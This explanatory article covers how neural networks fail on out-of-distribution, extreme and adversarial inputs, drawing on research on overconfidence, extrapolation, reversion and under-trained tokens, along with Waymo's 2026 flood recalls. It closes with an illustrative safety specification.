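# Training neural networks to withstand out-of-distribution and extreme inputs

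## Networks, confidence and the kinds of unusual input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a computer runs examples with known answers through the function and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs roughly match the answers. The trained network usually does well on new inputs that resemble its training examples. On inputs that don't, the output can be badly wrong but look normal. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call wrong predictions made with high confidence "silent failures."

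Unfamiliar inputs are hard to avoid in practice. Mądry and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness* that people use machine learning on different distributions from the ones they train it on. The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs from which the training examples came. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that this distribution would produce rarely or never. Changing how a network is trained can reduce failures on OOD inputs, but judging such a change takes some knowledge of how the network turns an input into an answer.

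Classification means choosing one category from a fixed list. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a retailer who wants to sort product photos into ten categories: T-shirt, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. Each photo is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. Regression means predicting a quantity. For example, an imaginary storm forecaster could be a network that takes measurements such as sea temperature and the air pressure at a storm's centre and outputs tomorrow's peak wind speed.

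### From input to confidence

A layer of a network is a row of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, its bias. Stacking such layers with nothing else between them computes nothing more than a single layer could. ESIEE's *Neural Networks*, a lesson from a French engineering school, proves this by substituting the formula for one layer into the formula for the next, which gives a single weighted sum plus a constant.

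Designers put a simple nonlinear step between the layers. The most popular is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which makes training easier, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*.

ESIEE's worked example feeds four standardised measurements of a flower, 0.5, −1.0, 2.0 and 1.5, into a small network with three ReLU units and three classes. The first unit weights them by 1.0, 0.5, 0 and 1.0 and adds a bias of 0.1, which gives 1.6. The other two units give −0.75 and 2.05. ReLU changes the −0.75 to 0 and leaves the other two values unchanged. Weighted sums of 1.6, 0 and 2.05 then give each class a raw score, called a logit. The three logits are −0.25, 0.925 and 1.25.

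A network of this kind is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay above zero, the network is equivalent to one weighted sum. When a unit switches on or off, a different weighted sum applies. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into flat-sided regions, each with its own weighted sum. Far enough out in any direction, no more units switch, so the same weighted sum applies from there on. A theorem about confidence far from the data is based on this fact (see *Why networks go wrong on unusual inputs*).

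Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A classifier turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula, which for ten classes is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀))

where zⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ is its probability. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. ESIEE's three logits become 0.115, 0.371 and 0.514. The network's answer is the third class, and its confidence, meaning the largest class probability, is 51.4%.

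Softmax has no output for "none of these". If the clothing classifier is given a photo of a teapot, the formula still divides a total probability of 1 among ten garments. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to every logit changes nothing, but widening the gaps raises confidence. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 give the middle class 69%. Tripling all three would give it 97%, with no change in which class wins. High confidence therefore means only that the top logit is well above the others. Calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 97% confidence are right 97 times in 100, has to be checked on data.

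The storm forecaster has no softmax. Its last layer outputs one number, the wind speed, with no measure of confidence unless the designer adds a second output for it. When the forecaster fails, it outputs a wrong wind speed.

### The loss and gradient descent

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong an output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. In the 69% example, the loss is 0.37 if the class given 69% is correct and 2.30 if the class given 10% is correct. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by widening the gaps between logits even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

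A common loss for regression is half the squared difference between forecast and outcome. An error of 20 metres per second then adds a hundred times as much to the loss as an error of 2, so a few violent storms can dominate a training step.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Since the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, training steps the other way. Konkuk University's *Linear Regression via Gradient Descent* has the update rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

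w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss and ∇L(w) for its gradient. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Computing the gradient over every training example at every step would take far too much computation, so training uses a small random batch to estimate it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* describes a run on ImageNet's 1.28 million images in which 90 passes through the data, in batches of 256, take 450,000 updates. Averaging over batches leaves rare examples with little influence. A type of photo that makes up one in 10,000 training examples appears in about one batch in 40, where it is one image among 256.

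### Weight gradients and input gradients

The loss depends on the weights and on the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses the weight gradient: it holds the example fixed and changes the network. An attack, meaning a deliberate search for an input that makes the network fail, uses the input gradient: it holds the network fixed and changes the example. Patterson, in *Adversarial Examples*, describes attacks as taking gradients with respect to pixels instead of weights. In the notation of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, where θ is the weights, x the input, y the correct answer and δ a small change to the input, the two problems are

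- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)
- attack: choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose the correct class for ESIEE's flower is the second one, to which the network gave 37.1%. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, works backwards from the loss through the layers. At the logits, the gradient is the probabilities minus the right answer (0, 1, 0), which is 0.115, −0.629 and 0.514. After passing back through the ReLU units, it is −0.142, 0 and 0.085, with the middle value zero because that unit was off. Multiplying these three numbers by the flower's measurements gives the gradient for the first layer's weights, while multiplying them by those weights gives the gradient for the measurements. ESIEE calculates only the weight gradient, which is all that training needs, but the second multiplication gives an input gradient of −0.227, −0.071, 0.085 and −0.100.

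One training step on every weight and bias, at a learning rate of 0.1, raises the network's confidence in the correct class from 37% to 58%. Shifting each of the flower's four measurements by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the loss, with the weights unchanged, lowers that confidence from 37% to 35%. The drop is small, but the flower has only four numbers to shift, while a clothing photo has 784.

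Pardo and O'Reilly (2022) describe the same contrast geometrically in *Adversarial Examples*. Gradient descent changes the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's answer switches from one class to another, while an attack nudges the input across that boundary.

Many confusions about defences arise because writers say "gradient" without specifying which one they mean. Gradient clipping, for example, caps the size of the weight gradient during training. It does not cap the trained network's input gradient, which determines how much a tiny change in the input can change the loss. A claim that clipping makes a network less sensitive to its inputs therefore needs separate evidence.

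The opposite mistake is to assume that a network is safe because its input gradient is useless to an attack. The loss can be so flat or jagged around an input that the gradient doesn't show the attack how to change it, even though a nearby input causes a failure. This is called gradient masking, and a defence that relies on it stops the attack's search without removing the failures.

### Five kinds of unusual input

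"Unusual" covers several different problems, and a method that helps with one may do nothing for another.

| Kind | Definition | Clothing classifier | Storm forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far outlier | OOD input that does not resemble the training data | Random noise | Gibberish from a broken sensor |
| Near outlier | OOD input that resembles the training data | A glove | A winter gale, if all the training storms were tropical |
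| Extreme input | Input with some quantity beyond, or at the very end of, the training range | A boot in far harsher light than in any training photo | A storm with record low pressure |
| Marginal input | Input at the edge of the training distribution, with few similar training examples | A sandal with straps up to the knee | A storm of ordinary strength in a month that seldom has one |
| Adversarial example | Input with a change, within the perturbation budget, that makes the network fail | A coat with slightly altered pixels that comes out as "dress" | Readings shifted by less than the instrument error, until the forecast misses |

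Whether an input counts as near or far depends on the training set, so a claim that a network "handles far outliers" means little unless it names that set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add a middle group and sort image collections by their distance from the training data, which they measure with CLIP, a network that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. SVHN, a collection of house-number photos, falls in the middle group for networks trained on the CIFAR photo collections but in the far group for networks trained on another collection, TinyImageNet.

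Extreme and marginal inputs overlap, but they differ often enough to need separate names. An extreme input has at least one quantity at or past the end of its range. A marginal input can have every quantity well inside its range but in a rare combination, such as an August storm with November's sea temperature. Collecting more data of the usual sort will eventually supply some marginal inputs, but it may never supply a storm stronger than any on record.

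The adversarial example differs from everything else in the table because its definition refers to the network as well as the data. A glove is an outlier for every classifier trained on those ten categories, but an altered coat is adversarial only for a network that misclassifies it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that the same altered image often fools other networks too. They use "natural" for any input that arose without hostile intent. An adversarial example is then a misclassified input that is close to a natural one. Common measures of closeness are the largest change to any single pixel, the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values, and the number of pixels that differ. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed under the chosen measure.

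The criterion for success also varies. A glove has no correct label among the ten garments, so the best the classifier can do is output low confidence. The harshly lit boot, the strappy sandal and the altered coat all have correct labels, so low confidence on them is at best a partial success. Researchers therefore score outliers with AUROC and FPR95, and adversarial examples with robust accuracy (all defined in *Testing robustness by experiment*). The distinction is less clear in regression. A winter gale is an outlier to the tropical forecaster, but it still has a peak wind speed that a user would want to know.

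### Training-based defences

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples from the training distribution. Mądry and colleagues point out that this objective does not account for an adversary, so it is not surprising when the resulting network fails against one. Much the same is true of unusual inputs such as gloves and record storms. For example, a low average loss on ten kinds of garment does not directly constrain the output for a glove.

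A training-based defence changes the data, the loss or the update rule. Adding simulated record storms to the forecaster's training set changes the data. Penalising high confidence on photos of non-garments changes the loss, and also the data, because it requires adding such photos. Gradient clipping changes the update rule. These categories overlap. Adversarial training, for example, replaces each training image with the worst version a search can find within the budget. Mądry and colleagues write this as a new objective but also liken it to data augmentation, the common practice of training on modified copies of the data.

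Training a network to withstand unusual inputs builds the defence into its weights. A detector added after training leaves the weights unchanged and uses a separate test, sometimes a second network, to flag suspect inputs.

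## Why networks go wrong on unusual inputs

A network's output far from its training examples follows patterns that depend on the network's structure, the kind of input and the gaps in the training data. The most firmly proven of these is that ReLU classifiers grow more confident as inputs move farther from the training data.

### Confidence far from the data

Multiplying all the numbers in a classifier's input by the same growing factor moves the input away from the all-zero input along a straight ray. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every starting input, a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 100% along this ray. The theorem covers the convolutional and residual designs common in image recognition, but not transformers, the usual design for language models, because their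 attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear.

The proof starts from the flat-sided regions described earlier. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on-off patterns and finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return to it. Because the number of regions is finite, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

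In that last region the logits are Vz + a, where z is the input, V is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and a is a list of constants. Write vₖ for the row of class k. At the input αx, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ)

Let k be the class whose row gives the largest product with x. For every other class l, the first term is then positive and grows in proportion to α, while the second stays fixed. The gap between class k and every other class therefore grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the probability of class k tends to 1.

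The theorem requires that no region's V contain two identical rows. If the two leading classes had the same row, the gap between them would stay constant and they would keep sharing the probability. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate it, unless its output is constant anyway. The "almost" in "almost every" excludes directions in which two different rows tie exactly.

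Suppose a classifier has two classes and one input number x, and its logit gap in the outermost region is 0.2x − 0.4. Its confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). The last column of the table shows the effect of dividing both logits by 10 before the softmax. This is temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, with a temperature of 10.

| x | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 10 |
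|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 2 | 88% | 55% |
| 52 | 10 | 99.995% | 73% |
| 502 | 100 | Above 99.999% | 99.995% |

With the temperature, confidence reaches 99.995% at x = 502 instead of x = 52. A higher temperature would move that point further out but not remove it. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs doesn't catch these inputs, because the network gives them high confidence.

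The argument applies regardless of what the input shows. The winning class depends on the direction of the ray and on weights learned for other purposes. The theorem therefore matters most where inputs have no natural upper limit. For example, a flower measurement entered in the wrong unit can fall far outside the training range.

### Why images are a special case

If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), multiplying a photo by a large enough factor produces values above 1. The result is no longer a photo, so photos cannot reach the limit in the theorem.

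Hein and colleagues tested how well limiting pixel values to a valid range protects against overconfidence. They scaled up images of random noise until an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence on each one. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, so they moved each of those values to the nearest valid one. Confidence stayed above 95% for 98.7% of the images on the MNIST network and for 99.9% on the other two.

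At a factor of 8.1, this sets about seven in eight of the noise image's values to full brightness, so the result looks nothing like a CIFAR-10 photo. The theorem guarantees nothing about valid images, but the construction in its proof still produces some on which the network fails with high confidence.

The same paper proposes a training method that lowers confidence on noise (see *Training on outliers to lower false confidence*). The method makes the scaling factors larger in most cases but cannot remove the far-away effect. Removing that effect requires a change to the network's design (see *Proving bounds on a network's behaviour*).

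### Straight lines in regression

The storm forecaster doesn't output a confidence score, but its output is also piecewise linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on known mathematical functions and examined their predictions outside the training range. Along any direction from the all-zero input, the predictions became straight lines almost immediately beyond it. A line fitted to these predictions always accounted for more than 99% of their variation.

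The finite number of regions guarantees only that the network's output along a ray eventually becomes a straight line, perhaps a very long way out. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a two-layer network, the slope's deviation from its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. The proof assumes infinitely wide layers and infinitely small training steps, but in their experiments networks of various depths, widths and learning rates behaved the same way.

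For example, the force of wind on a wall grows roughly with the square of the wind speed. Suppose a network fits this curve well up to 40 metres per second, then continues in a straight line at the slope it had reached. At 80 metres per second, its answer will be a quarter too low. The network could still score very well when tested on ordinary storms, because tests within the training range don't measure errors outside it.

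In the experiments, networks extrapolated linear functions if the training data covered every direction, but failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. When one input was constant in the training data, or some inputs were always on the same side of zero, errors on linear functions were much larger outside the training range. Similarly, a forecasting model trained only on storms that formed at one latitude has no data on the effect of latitude, so it may get that effect wrong even if the true relation is linear.

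Replacing ReLU with another nonlinear step changes the shape of the extrapolation. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when that step resembled the target function, as when a network built from tanh units (which flatten out at both ends) learned a tanh curve. Depth also mattered, since with squaring units a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic well but a four-layer network did not. A designer who knows the true form of a relation can build it into the network, but for most problems nobody knows it. One example is forecasting cyclones stronger than any in a weather model's training data (see *Training on synthetic extremes to get right answers*).

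### Reversion to a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' outputs tended to converge on a single value as inputs became less like the training data. This is close to the opposite of the growth with distance described so far. The value was often close to the best constant guess, the output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the frequency of each class in the training set, or 10% each for ten equally common garments. For a wind-speed forecaster trained on squared error, it is the average wind speed in the training set.

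The researchers tested networks on eight datasets, including photos, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The unusual inputs included blurred images, sketches in place of photographs and patients from a different country. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' outputs came to the constant guess.

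Some of the networks output a standard deviation with each prediction, and this standard deviation rose as the inputs became more unusual. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that all outputs shrink.

Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the network's features, the numbers its intermediate layers compute. In the networks they examined, the weights of later layers responded strongly only to the few combinations of features that training examples produce. Unusual inputs produced other combinations, so the signal weakened as it passed through the later layers. The biases, which are the same for every input, then dominated the output. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the biases alone gave an output close to the best constant guess.

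The evidence from the shifted Amazon reviews is weaker than it looks, because it comes only from reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection by itself pushes the result towards reversion. The results on images don't depend on this selection.

Reversion can still be a serious failure. A forecaster that reverts will predict an average wind speed for a record storm. A clothing classifier that reverts has low confidence, but it still picks a garment unless it has a way to abstain. Designers can make use of reversion by changing the constant guess. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network that ignored its input would predict 0 for abstaining and −3.5 for every class, since a fixed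 guess is right one time in ten. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network abstained more often.

### Where growth and reversion conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the results cover different inputs. The theorem of Hein and colleagues requires inputs of unlimited size, while the theory of Kang and colleagues assumes input vectors of length at most 1.

A network's predictions can revert towards an even guess on inputs of ordinary size that point in an unfamiliar direction, yet grow more confident on inputs that lie far out. A ReLU network without biases can show both effects. Doubling its input doubles the output of every layer, including the logits. Suppose an unfamiliar input gives two classes a logit gap of 0.02. The network's confidence is then 50.5%, almost an even guess. Multiplying that input by 500 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

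The same distinction probably applies to regression. A storm with record low pressure lies further along a direction that the training data already cover, so the network is more likely to fail by extrapolating in a straight line. A satellite image ruined by blur contains no record value, so reversion is more plausible. This is an inference from separate experiments, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when reversion will occur.

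The two accounts lead to different predictions among valid images, and the measurements by Hein and colleagues are mixed. Their ordinarily trained MNIST network had an average confidence of 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on clothing photos and 46% on noise. Confidence fell as the images looked less like digits, which fits reversion, although 46% is still far above the 10% of an even guess across ten digits. Their CIFAR-10 network fits reversion less well. It averaged 95% on its own test photos, but its confidence was higher on noise (83%) than on photos from CIFAR-100 (76%), a collection with other classes.

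Averages also hide the worst cases. When the researchers searched near each noise image for the highest confidence they could find, average confidence rose to 100% on both networks. Kang and colleagues likewise report that adversarial examples do not follow the pattern. On an MNIST network, these inputs produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and outputs further from the constant guess. They suggest that an attack steers the input towards the combinations that the weights respond to most. Reversion is therefore a tendency across many inputs that nobody chose to cause errors, and it is not guaranteed for any single one.

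### Features that stop being informative

Kang and colleagues found another exception in networks that estimate age from photos of faces. Blurring the photos moved the estimates towards the constant guess, but adding specks of noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect the networks had come to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, which would explain the higher estimates.

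Training strengthens any feature that helps predict the answers in the training set, even if it doesn't help elsewhere. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A network trained on these images can reach a low loss by relying on either the animal or the sand. Xu and colleagues connect this to their result on linear functions, which requires the training data to cover every direction. A training set in which two features always occur together doesn't meet this requirement, because it lacks some combinations of them.

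This failure does not require an extreme quantity, unlike the far-away effect. A photo of a camel on a beach is a marginal or near-outlier input, but its parts are ordinary. The network can still be highly confident, because the misleading feature may be present at full strength. Adding a million more photos of camels in deserts to the training data would not help, but a modest number of photos of camels elsewhere might.

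### Tokens that training rarely touched

A network can also fail on unusual inputs because training barely adjusted the part that handles them. Language models provide a clear example. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. If that sample differs from the text used to train the model, the vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely or never appear in training.

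Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They tested all 50,257 tokens on a GPT-3 model, and a second round with ChatGPT left 374 that caused trouble. They counted about 133 of these as truly weird. Most of the others were harmless fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". Many of the weird tokens looked like leftover text from online shops, game logs and Reddit, and Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the models had seldom seen them in training.

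*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains how a token's absence from the training data affects its embedding, and tests the explanation across many models. In a model with separate tables for reading and writing tokens, a training step changes a token's input embedding only if that token occurs in the batch, except for weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. The embedding of an absent token therefore stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero. In models that use one table for both purposes, every step pushes the embeddings of absent tokens in a shared direction, because those tokens are never the correct next token. Their embeddings are then not quite arbitrary, but they still carry no information about what the tokens mean.

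These traces let Land and Bartolo identify possibly under-trained tokens from the weights alone. They prompted each model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary, and confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

A comparison of two models supports this explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same data as its tokenizer, and 10 of its 993 suspect tokens were confirmed. OLMo v1.7 7B uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 178 of its 993 were confirmed. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Because OLMo's training data are public, Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred in them. The counts correlated strongly with the traces in the weights, for both common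 and rare tokens.

Newer models still have under-trained tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a paper on tokenizers for programming code, reports that 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, one of three code models it examined, came from variable names and their parts. It attributes this to tokenizers fitting a few large code repositories too closely. Rarity does not explain every troubling token, however. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B that seem to result from appearing too often in the training data.

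*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the recent Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. When asked about "fort awesome", one model described an icon library. Without the space, "fortawesome" became a single faulty token, and the model described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues classed 12% to 20% of each model's vocabulary as faulty. That figure is not comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because it includes any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the letters of, and a model can misspell a token it met often in training.

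Tang and colleagues repaired faulty tokens without changing the model's weights, by replacing each one with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens, so in most cases the text itself was not the obstacle. It is less certain how far this supports under-training as the cause, because splitting a token into smaller pieces may make its letters easier to spell and count however much training the token had. The 85% also depended on a separate search for the best replacement for each token. Splitting each token into the two pieces it was built from fixed only 38% to 44% in the three models where they tried it.

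## Stating which inputs matter and what the network should do

No single training method fixes overconfidence far from the data, straight-line extrapolation and reversion to a constant guess. A developer who wants to reduce failures therefore starts with a written specification, which has four parts:

- **Families of unusual input.** Two people should be able to sort the same input the same way. "Violent storms" is too vague, but "storms with a central pressure below 900 hectopascals" is not.
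- **Expected frequency.** This is how often the network will meet each family in use, which may differ greatly from how often it met that family in training.
- **Required behaviour.** Each requirement needs a number that a test can check.
- **Fallback.** This is what happens when the network can't do what the specification requires, such as sending a photo to a member of staff.

Whether a defence is worth having can depend on how often outliers occur. Suppose the clothing retailer receives 100,000 photos a day, of which 100 show something other than a garment. A network that flags 95% of these outliers and 5% of the garments will flag 95 outliers and 4,995 garments, so about 98% of the photos that staff check will be garments. If one photo in ten were an outlier, the same network would flag 9,500 outliers and 4,500 garments, and most checks would find an outlier.

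### Three required behaviours

An answer is right if the classifier's top class is correct, or if the storm forecaster's predicted wind speed is within a stated margin of the true speed, such as 5 metres per second.

A network that is required to signal uncertainty must either report confidence below a stated threshold or abstain. For the clothing classifier, this is the only sensible requirement when the input is a glove.

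Stability means that small perturbations don't change the answer. For a classifier, the top class at x + δ must equal the top class at x for every change δ within the perturbation budget. This definition doesn't depend on the correct class, so a network can be stable and wrong. For example, if a dataset contains photos of ten equally common types of garment, including coats, a network that labels every photo a coat is perfectly stable but has an accuracy of 10%.

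The earlier two-class example, with a logit gap of 0.2x − 0.4, shows that a network can have one of these behaviours without another. Its answer changes only at x = 2. At x = 52, confidence is 99.995% and no shift smaller than 50 changes the answer, but if the training data all lay between 0 and 4, there is no reason to expect that answer to be right. At x = 2.1, confidence is 50.5%, so the output indicates uncertainty, but lowering x by 0.2 switches the class.

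The earlier experiments showed the same separation. For example, the network that Kang and colleagues trained to abstain avoided some wrong answers on noisy photos but didn't give the right ones.

The requirements can also conflict. A forecasting network that abstains whenever the pressure is below its training range will never give a confident wrong forecast for a record storm, but it can't give a useful one either. A stability requirement can be too strict if, for example, the forecast must stay the same when the pressure changes by 20 hectopascals, because the network then has to ignore real differences between storms. It would make more sense to require stability only for changes close to the instrument's measurement error.

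### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, failed publicly in 2026 on a rare kind of input that it had already simulated. In February, it introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates driving scenes as a car's cameras and lidar (a laser range sensor) would record them. The simulator is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, the simulator can produce situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Engineers can change the weather or create a whole scene by describing it in words. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water.

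Waymo presented such simulations both as a way to prepare its driving software and as a tougher safety benchmark. No public source found so far shows whether Waymo used the simulated floods for training or testing, which are different uses (see *Training on synthetic extremes to get right answers*).

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. The water swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the car had detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

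Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles running the fifth and sixth generations of its driving software. According to Waymo, a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water on higher-speed roads.

On this account, the car at least partly recognised the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The detection may have been too weak to trigger a stop, the route-planning software may have given it too little weight, or a hand-written rule may have been wrong. Training on more floods might help with a weak detection but wouldn't correct a faulty rule. No public source found so far attributes the failure to the training of any one network.

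A later recall gave more specific causes. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed with NHTSA in July 2026, Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It attributed this to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Better recognition would fix only the second fault.

#### Keeping the cars away from water

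On the day of the accident, Waymo tightened weather-related limits and changed its maps to restrict where and when its cars could drive, as an interim remedy for the floods. Engineers call the conditions in which a system may drive its operational design domain. Narrowing this domain makes dangerous inputs less frequent but doesn't change what the car does if it meets one.

That happened in Atlanta in May, with the interim remedy in place. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out. These advisories are one of several inputs to its weather monitoring. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

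Waymo said that an empty car in Atlanta "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of a car in Atlanta stopped in water almost up to its headlights. A requirement to stop therefore needs to specify where, because stopping in deep water is too late.

It is unclear whether a final remedy exists. On 11 May, NHTSA wrote to Waymo that the company had not supplied one and had to file an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September after further software changes, which CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists as faster reactions to changing weather, better detection of floodwater and adjusted navigation. No amended report found so far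 identifies these changes as the final remedy.

#### Stopping in the road

On 18 November, 2.31 inches of rain fell on central San Francisco, nearly as much as the city averages in all of November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, still counted at least five cars stuck on flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped in a flooded intersection, and remote operators moved it to the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts.

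Waymo paused its Bay Area service that morning and resumed it the next day. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company paused service again on 23 November, this time before the storms arrived. Waymo wrote that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads".

A specification limited to the recall's wording could have missed several of the November cars, because they were at city intersections and the recall concerned higher-speed roads. Press reports don't establish whether the cars stopped on purpose or because the water disabled them. If they stopped on purpose, they may have recognised the water and avoided driving further into it, but the fallback was at fault because it left them blocking traffic.

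Stopping is especially harmful when many cars do it at once. During a power cut in December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. At least 63 had to be retrieved manually, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights.

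An average frequency hides this clustering. Suppose a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week and encounters an impassable flood once in a million trips. The average is one encounter every two weeks, which a small team of remote operators could handle. If all 26 of the year's encounters happen in a single morning, they may overwhelm the same team. The specification should give the number expected in a bad storm as well as the average.

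### An illustrative specification for floods

The specification below is illustrative. The numbers are invented and don't describe Waymo's own requirements.

| Family of inputs | Expected frequency | Required behaviour | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow standing water | Every rainy day | Right answer: judge it passable in 99% of test scenes, then drive through slowly | If in doubt, treat it as deep |
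| Deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit | Once in a million trips, but up to 20 cases in one storm | Right answer: flag it at least 65 metres ahead in 99% of test scenes. Action: stop before the water after every flag | Take another route. If there is none, leave the traffic lane and call a remote operator |
| Water of unknown depth | Most heavy storms | Admission of uncertainty: report the depth as unknown. Action: as for deep water | As for deep water |
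| Deep water seen through spray, glare or slight sensor error | Most heavy storms | Stability: no change within the stated budget turns "deep" into "passable" | Keep the most cautious recent answer |
| Deep water with no weather warning, as from a burst main | Rare, at an unknown rate | As for deep water, without using weather data | As for deep water |

The 65 metres come from the distance the car needs to stop. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers 17.9 metres per second. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels 9 metres before it brakes. Braking at a gentle 3 metres per second squared takes another v²/2a = 17.9² / 6, or about 53 metres, for a total of 62. At 20 miles per hour, the total is only 18 metres. A network that recognises deep water from 30 metres away would therefore be good enough at 20 miles per hour but not at 40.

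Recognition and action need separate tests because either can fail alone. A car could flag every flood, scoring 100% on recognition, and still not stop for any of them. Counting only the floods the car entered would expose the failure, but the developer wouldn't know which part to repair. Even when both parts work well, their errors add up. If the car flags 99% of floods and stops after 99% of those flags, it stops for about 98% of floods.

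Without the row for shallow water, a car could satisfy the other rows by stopping at every puddle. It would never enter a flood, but it would block roads every time it rained.

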